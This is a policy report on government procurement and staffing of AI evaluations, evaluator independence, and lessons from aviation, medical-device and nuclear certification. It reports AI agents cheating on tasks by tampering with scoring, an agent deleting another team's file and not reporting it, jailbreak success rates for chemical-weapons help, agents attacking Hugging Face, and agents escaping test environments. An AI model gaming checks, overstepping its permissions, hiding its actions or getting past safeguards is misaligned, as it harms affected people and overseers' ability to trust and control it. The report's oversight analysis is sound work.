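CAISSI developed a chemistry test called DualChem with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results but does not let the laboratory pay the company. Such an agreement is attractive to a centre with a budget of $10 million, but this one was slow to produce a test. Scale published DualChem 20 months after the partners announced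 the agreement in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts put together 600 realistic questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the best models are better than the typical model at this kind of chemistry.

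Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

A score of 67 per cent doesn't show how much a model would help a novice. Measuring that would take a trial with volunteers, like the one at Los Alamos.

CAISI should also protect itself against Scale's other commercial interests. Scale sells training data to AI companies, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025, four months after the partnership began. Scale told FedScoop that it keeps the test questions away from models. A government should get that assurance in writing, along with a ban on using the questions, or close copies of them, in any data the company sells.

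### What to put in the agreement

An agency that asks only for "an assessment of chemical risk" might get a score on a public quiz. A better specification describes the attacker and states the model version, whether safeguards are on, how many attempts the model gets and how much effort the evaluator must put into elicitation. The agency should also ask for the test and the complete logs, so that another team can repeat the work. The fee should be the same whatever the result.

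A government's contract with an evaluator does not oblige a developer to give the evaluator access to its model. The European Commission can appoint the evaluator as an independent expert under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. A British or American agency should get the developer's written consent before it starts paying the evaluator.

One visit is often too short. In July 2026 OpenAI invited three investigators to its premises for two days to study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their draft reports pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI provided more and invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free computing. That would have been 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget, so an agency that wants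 to pay for an evaluation itself needs to include computing in the price.

Developers will also want to see findings before the public does. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could use, but the agreement should set a date after which the evaluator can publish anyway. The government should get the findings as soon as the developer does. METR's report states whether OpenAI's redactions removed anything important to the report's conclusions, and a government could require such a statement in every evaluation report.

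### Who sells evaluations in 2026

Governments have few independent evaluators to choose from. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association, has only twelve members. Between July and November 2026, one evaluator, METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, placed six people inside Anthropic and reviewed parts of the company's risk report. A government that hired METR for a large project might therefore delay somebody else's review.

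| Evaluator | Type | Recent work | Money and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic | Takes no payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free computing |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Evaluations and incident investigations | 38% of 2025 income came from OpenAI and Anthropic employees |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological tests | Contracts from the EU and the United States |
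| Scale AI | Company | DualChem | Sells data to AI companies; Meta bought 49% of it |
| Goodfire | Company | Assessment of OpenAI from inside the company | Anthropic invested in it in 2025 |
| Gray Swan | Company | Public tracker of safety tests | Credits Meta on one benchmark |

Larger contractors, such as the defence and technology firm Booz Allen, also evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Syphard has a competing service to sell, but a buyer can easily check what a proposed test leaves out.

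### What Gray Swan can measure from outside

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a good example of work that a government would not need to do itself. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company keeps the test questions private.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

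OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The test had only 25 scenarios, so if Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheats in some situations and never in others, its figure could be off by nearly 20 points either way. It would still be far worse than the leaders. The gap between the two OpenAI models may reflect only a handful of runs, so it is not a good reason for a buyer to choose one over the other.

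In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about more serious settings. The argument is plausible, but Gray Swan's scenarios do not test it.

Another benchmark measures how often an attack on a model's safeguards gets help with chemical weapons. A single attempt worked 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would give them about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success against Astra and 95 per cent against Neon.

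Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. Its November contest attracted 4,508 people, more attackers than any government testing team has on staff, and 1,179 of them broke a model's safeguards at least once.

A tracker of released models can't show what unreleased models, or models without their safeguards, could do. Gray Swan also has its own interests. It published a result for a model under its Cygnet brand, and in December it added a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. A government buyer should ask what Meta contributed.

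### How evaluators depend on AI companies

Even a non-profit can get much of its money from the industry's employees. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave another 6 per cent, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It discloses more than most organisations do, but its policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who left last month with $40 million in stock would not count. Such donors are likely to become more important now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

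Staff ties are harder to avoid in a small field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes people moving between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund evaluators, and asks whether the public would accept the same arrangement for oil or tobacco. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies responded to general criticism of such ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that their former employees are well suited to this work.

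Evaluators have tried to set their own rules through AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025 (Transluce, *Governance*). It includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the question doesn't cover people who have just left a company or are about to join one. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, but a government contract could ask directly about jobs, consulting and offers over the past four years, the period that the journal PNAS uses for competing interests.

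Evaluators may depend on AI developers most for access. An evaluator that angers a developer one year may be denied access the next, even if the government funds its work.

Contracting therefore shifts much of the reliance on former AI company staff from government to the evaluators, but does not end it. This still helps because the agency can hire two evaluators with different ties and compare their answers. The agency can often avoid former company staff altogether when buying biology or chemistry tests, but rarely when buying elicitation.

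### Licences, neutral assignment and a clearing house

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose the most ambitious reform, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and assign an evaluator to each audit. Developers would no longer choose or directly pay their evaluators. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to having an agency do the testing because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

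Accreditation requires some agreement on what good work looks like. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests only because it was trained to. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. A clearing house could still check an evaluator's finances, security and statistics now, and wait to prescribe methods for testing loss of control until researchers know more.

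Neutral assignment needs a larger pool of evaluators than exists today. If five accredited evaluators could test for cyber risk, two might have ties to the developer, one might have an investor among the developer's rivals and another might be busy, leaving only one and making random assignment impossible. The voluntary fee is another weakness, because the companies with the most to hide could opt out.

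A bill that Anthropic drafted would require much less of evaluators. The company had been quietly pitching it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), before Politico published the text in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

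Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, includes both standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that under Anthropic's version evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems likely if developers pay their own evaluators, since a ban on payment for good results does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why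 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

| Remedy | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays | The evaluator no longer needs the developer's money | Reliance on access, staff ties, donors |
| Forum's conditions for evaluators inside companies | No company ownership, no payment tied to findings | Nobody can enforce them |
| Accreditation or licensing | The weakest evaluators drop out | Few agreed methods for loss of control |
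| Neutral assignment | Developers can't shop for a gentle evaluator | Too few evaluators without ties |
| Registration only, as in Anthropic's draft | A public duty to report imminent risks | Competition to please developers |

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. A government could adopt that rule immediately for its own contracts. The other reform it can make without a new law is to pay for evaluations itself, as the EU has already done.

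### What a competent buyer keeps in-house

An agency needs enough expertise of its own to reject bad work from contractors. CAISI planned to work with outside non-profits but listed checking the statistical validity of benchmarks as one of its own projects, which is a sensible division of work. About five people could manage a small set of contracts: a threat analyst and a subject specialist to write the specification, a machine-learning engineer and a statistician to check the results, and a lawyer to handle access and conflicts of interest.

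The engineer could also help choose the contractor, using a harder version of the trainees' hidden-ability exercise. The agency would give each bidder the altered model for two weeks and pay them all the same fee. A bidder that reports that the model is harmless should not get the contract. This test costs more than reading proposals, but it directly measures each bidder's skill at elicitation.

When the results arrive, the engineer should spend a few days trying to beat the contractor's score with different prompts and tools. If the score rises by 20 points, the contractor did not try hard enough, and the contract should let the agency send the work back. For a question set like DualChem, independent chemists could check a random 60 of the 600 answers in the key. If they found no mistakes, the error rate in the whole key would probably be below 5 per cent.

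This engineer is the hardest of the five to find without hiring a former AI company employee, though AISI could train one. The agency should also own the tests and logs from the start. Otherwise it will have to pay the same contractor every time a new model comes out, even if the last evaluation went badly.

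## When checking is handed to the companies being checked

Under delegated certification, the company being checked chooses who does the checking, whereas a government that hires an evaluator at least makes that choice itself. American aviation has worked this way for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this approach.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the regulator

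The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. Congress has long let the agency delegate some of these findings. Since 2009, the FAA has authorised Boeing to pick employees to make findings on the agency's behalf. They stay on Boeing's payroll and answer to Boeing managers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in the unit responsible for this work, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

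The manufacturer divides the work into certification plans, each listing the rules for one part of the aircraft and the tests or calculations that will show compliance. The FAA decides which plans to review itself. For the rest, Boeing's authorised employees examine the evidence and sign the findings. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 87 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

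The agency had a practical reason. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all this work itself.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the oncoming air and pulling a strong g-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

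In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time and needed a signal from only one angle sensor. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

Some FAA test pilots knew about this change. The inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not know, and that Boeing had not sent the agency an updated safety assessment. At about the same time, Boeing asked the training staff if it could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing wanted to keep training short, partly because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its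 technical pilots had deceived the training staff, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report shows why the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did not make up for the agency's ignorance. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew of the slow response, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

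The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of nine foreign regulators, the FAA and NASA, examined the FAA more closely. It reported in October 2019 that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among groups that did not share what they knew. The FAA had become so little involved that it could not judge for itself whether Boeing's plan for certifying MCAS was adequate. The panel thought FAA engineers who understood the software would probably have ordered a special review, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way.

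The FAA also relied on Boeing's judgement of how pilots would react. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a failed angle sensor sets off. A specialist in human factors (how people respond to machines) might have noticed this gap without having worked at Boeing.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. It still let airlines fly the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Delegation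 does not explain the FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft after the first crash, because the FAA's own analysts had produced the estimate.

### The 2020 law, and Boeing's return to self-certification

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a large-aircraft manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, and must assign each one an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will behave. The law authorised money for more engineers and for specialists in software and human factors.

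The employees still depended on Boeing after the law passed. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still influence salaries and the order of furloughs. A month earlier, a piece of the fuselage had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place.

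The FAA has also changed who inspects finished aircraft. It took over the final checks on each MAX in 2019 and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did them in alternate weeks, and by July 2026 their findings were similar enough for the agency to hand all the checks back to Boeing (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Administrator Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors could now concentrate on defects earlier in production.

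This is a sensible way to restore trust, because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own before it stepped back. But these checks only establish that an aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have passed every aircraft correctly and both crashes would still have happened. The FAA has become slower to approve designs. It approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026, more than five years after the first flight and after thousands of hours of testing, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

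### A certifier on the manufacturer's payroll

An outside certifier can fail too if the manufacturer hires it. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, to certify its breast implants. PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

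TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's paperwork and quality system for more than a decade. It announced its visits, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone, and it did not test the implants. An auditor who compared purchase and sales records could have seen that the factory bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors visited and found the fraud. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

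TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeals court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, but the manufacturer continues to pick and pay the auditor.

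### Peer review beside a strong regulator

American nuclear companies offer the best evidence that an industry can police itself. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work for about two weeks and rates the plant. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with other companies' plants, and the industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor ratings.

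The companies had good reason to take part, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their reactors. Most of them also sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. INPO doesn't lobby, and it keeps its reports confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them.

INPO also had the backing of the NRC and its resident inspectors. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly told the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that it was badly run, and little changed. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed its criticism on the company's board, and the top executives left. INPO's reviewers had seen the problem years before the public did, but it took a regulator with the power to close the plant to get the owner to act.

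The nuclear industry's own inspection body, INPO, and the government regulator, the NRC, can both miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Neither body had noticed the damage.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it asks for:

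1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that confirms the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open putting the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and the document sets no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility",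 according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The third layer sounds most like certification, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but PIP's history supports the point. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can also decide how much the oversight covers.

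In one respect the accord delegates more than the FAA ever did. The FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's employees applied, and it could take the work back, as it did in 2019 and 2022. Under the accord, the companies also write the standards, and the government has no approval power.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, is supposed to follow up. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. When Trump named them, the Force had no budget or legal authority, so it could not hire testers or demand access to a model. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director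 Jay Clayton* (2026).

The charter that the Force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, and Michael is to build a system through which companies report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A reporting system would be useful, but the FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that somebody must also connect the information in separate reports. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and its investigation has legal force, which the accord lacks.

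### Plans for a self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is not part of the government, but the law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

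Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this arrangement for AI in July 2026. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and technical experts would test them for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

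OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but that nobody has explained how it would enforce the standards.

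Supporters argue that such a body could start quickly, and INPO, which started in nine months, is a good precedent. It could use people who know how companies train frontier models, and industry money could pay for far more staff and computing than CAISSI's $10 million a year does. It might also be steadier than the administration, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and got OpenAI to change a model before release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Collin Burns's removal from the American testing centre makes the worry about White House control hard to dismiss.

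Critics answer that industry knowledge is useful only if somebody outside can question it. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the companies to choose narrow measures of safety if left alone (*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Council on Foreign Relations). He thinks self-regulation can work, but wants a national laboratory or research center to bring in security concerns and a government overseer that public-interest groups can take disputes to. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute about the lessons of financial crises, likewise accepts a self-regulatory body only as part of regulation.

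Another objection concerns funding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that only neutral money fund the work of defining "safe", while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They also warn that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see.

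Limited government capacity is a weaker reason to delegate checking in AI than it was in aviation. The FAA had to make thousands of findings on each design, whereas a handful of AI companies release a few frontier models a year. By the earlier rough estimate, seven or eight specialists could read those companies' risk reports. Officials' lack of knowledge is a harder problem, and delegation tends to make it worse because they get no practice at judgements they no longer make.

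AI companies also lack some of the conditions that made INPO work. They may share the fear that one company's disaster would lead to new rules for all of them, but they compete fiercely for the same customers and guard their methods. A reviewer on loan from a rival would see the methods the host most wanted to hide. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent reviewers, and it would still need a government regulator like the NRC alongside it.

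### Signs that delegation has gone too far

An official can look for the following signs without being able to test a model personally.

| Warning sign | How to check | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot explain a recent approval without calling the company | Pick one and ask for the evidence, the main assumption and what would have changed the decision | FAA and MCAS |
| The agency's file describes an older version of the product | Compare its dates with the company's list of changes | FAA and MCAS |
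| The people who check depend on the company for pay or promotion | Ask who sets their salaries, and whether they can contact the agency privately | Boeing, PIP |
| The company always knows when inspectors are coming | Count the unannounced visits | PIP |
| Findings go unresolved and nothing happens | List those more than six months old and the penalty for each | Peach Bottom before 1987 |
| The agency could not take the work back | Ask who would do it next month, and with what access | The White House accord |

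A long period in which the agency rejects none of the company's findings is harder to interpret, because the company may be doing good work. The agency can find out by doing some of the checks itself, as the FAA did when it and Boeing took alternate weeks checking finished aircraft. Taking turns made sense there because aircraft from one production line are nearly identical. AI models differ much more, so the company and the government should test the same model and compare results.

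When choosing which of a company's findings to check, an agency should start with whatever is new, whatever the company changed after the last review, and whatever depends on an untested assumption about how people will behave. MCAS met all three conditions. For an AI model, the agency might begin with a safeguard that the developer replaced after testing, or with a claim that staff would notice and stop a misbehaving agent in time. Choosing at random would not be enough, because if one of 1,000 findings is disastrously wrong, an agency that repeats 50 has only a 5 per cent chance of including it.

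## A worked staffing plan with costs and dates

Suppose a mid-sized country has no AI evaluators today and wants, within three years, about 60 technical staff who can run and interpret its own tests, without employing anyone who has worked at an AI lab. At mostly British pay rates, the staff would cost about £19 million over three years and £7.5 million a year after that. By the end of the third year, nearly all could run a routine test without help, but only about 20 could draw out the full ability of an unfamiliar model. None would have worked on a frontier training run.

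### What a year of expert work costs

The cost per productive expert-year is:

(recruitment + training + annual cost × years served) ÷ (years served − time to competence)

Earlier estimates mostly left out the cost of recruitment. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) reports that 37 per cent of the British government's digital recruitment campaigns fail, so a department needs about 1.6 campaigns to fill a post. If each campaign takes £10,000 of staff time, which is a guess, filling a post costs about £16,000. This plan adds that cost to every route, because an official who moves leaves a vacancy behind and a contract also takes time to agree. Training costs cover a share of a senior evaluator's time. An asterisk marks an assumption, and dollars convert at $1.35 to the pound.

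| Route | Annual cost | Training | Time to competence | Basis for annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral hire | £167,000 | None* | 3 months* | Top of AISI's scale, with pension |
| Seconded academic | £226,000 | £10,000* | 3 months* | NSF's costs for a borrowed professor |
| Fellow | £104,000* | £42,000* | 12 months* | AISI's level 4, with pension |
| Trained civil servant | £84,000* | £42,000* | 12 months* | £65,000 salary, with pension |
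| National-laboratory scientist | £370,000* | None* | 1 month* | $500,000 a year, overheads included |
| Contractor | £250,000* | None* | 1 month* | Three times the trained civil servant |

The fellow's salary is the midpoint of the £85,000 to £95,000 band in the AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The total is close to the $134,000 that Horizon spends on a fellow in the first year. AAAS fellows get $99,000 to $129,000, according to Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*.

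The academic's figure is an average for all sciences. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that 63 of NSF's 162 borrowed staff earned more than the top rate for senior federal executives, and 36 of those 63 worked in computing or engineering. An American machine-learning professor would therefore probably cost more than £226,000, though a British one might cost less. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised a research post involving language models at £96,000 to £115,000. With a pension and NSF's allowances for living costs and travel, that comes to about £158,000 a year.

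The laboratory figure may be somewhat high. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) gives operating costs of $3.45 billion and 9,340 employees, or about $369,000 per employee. In 2023 the equivalent was $331,000 at Argonne and $209,000 at Ames, according to Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025), which profiles several laboratories. But these averages include support staff, and a laboratory has to recover their cost in its charges for scientists.

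The contractor's figure is the least reliable, because published day rates for frontier evaluators are hard to find. The Stack reported that the British government believes contractors and consultants cost three times more than civil servants. On that basis, a contractor would charge about £1,100 a day, and an elicitation specialist could easily charge twice as much.

For a trained civil servant who stays five years, the calculation is:

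(£16,000 + £42,000 + £84,000 × 5) ÷ (5 − 1) = £119,500

| Route | Cost per productive year, staying 5 years | Staying 2 years | Speed | Depth | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained civil servant | £120,000 | £226,000 | A year | Routine tests after one year, elicitation after two | High |
| Fellow | £145,000 | £266,000 | Months to hire, then a year | Much the same | High if the government pays |
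| Lateral hire | £179,000 | £200,000 | Months, if anyone accepts | Whole evaluations, including training questions | Low without recusal |
| Contractor | £257,000 | £269,000 | One month by direct award, six or more by tender | Varies by firm | Mixed: staff ties, reliance on access |
| Seconded academic | £307,000 (4 years) | £338,000 | Three to six months | Strong on test design and statistics | Mixed: grants and computing credits |
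| National-laboratory scientist | £380,000 | £394,000 | Fast once an agreement exists | Deep in one subject | Falling as laboratories adopt company models |

The academic's cost allows for 50 days a year of private research and covers only four years because of the American limit on assignments. At British pay, it would fall to about £217,000 over four years, less than the contractor's cost.

### If people leave after two years

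The trained civil servant is the cheapest if everyone stays five years. If everyone leaves after two, the lateral hire is the cheapest, because a trainee will have spent half that time learning. The civil servant becomes cheaper than the lateral hire once both stay a little over two years. In practice, one may stay longer than the other. Some AISI staff who turned down company pay described their work to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay long. A lateral hire who leaves after two years costs £200,000 per productive year, compared with £120,000 for a trained civil servant who stays five.

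This makes a large pay rise for trained officials good value. If moving an official to the top of AISI's pay scale after two years kept them for three more, each productive year would cost about £182,000, compared with £226,000 if they left.

Early departures would also weaken the team. If the 48 officials and fellows each stayed two years, the government would have to train 24 new people every year, and half the team would always be learning. Hardly anyone would stay long enough to become good at elicitation.

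### The first three months

| Route | Staff at month 3 | Month 12 | Month 36 | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 8 | 20 | 36 | Running tests, reading logs, cyber tasks, elicitation later |
| Fellows | 0 | 6 | 12 | Building and maintaining tests |
| Academics | 0 | 4 | 4 | Designing tests, measuring uncertainty |
| Laboratory scientists | 0 | 2 | 3 | Biological, chemical and nuclear questions |
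| Contractors | 2 | 8 | 5 | Teaching, elicitation, second opinions |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 60 | |

The government can start with eight officials on loan, at least half of them security testers from its intelligence agencies. The director does not have to come from an AI company. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in spring 2026, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ. The government can hire two contractors quickly by direct award. The officials and contractors can install Inspect, run public tests on open-weight models and check whether they get the published scores. Ministers will learn little about new dangers from these tests, but the team will find out what it cannot yet do.

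Officials also have to begin the slower work now by starting security clearances, opening talks with universities, publishing the main tender and advertising the training places inside government. They also need to ask developers for access to unreleased models, which the developers may refuse. Outside the United States, only AISI got access to Mythos Preview, so a smaller country should expect to test many models only after release. If it wants a legal right to access, it should start drafting the law in the first month.

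### From month 3 to month 12

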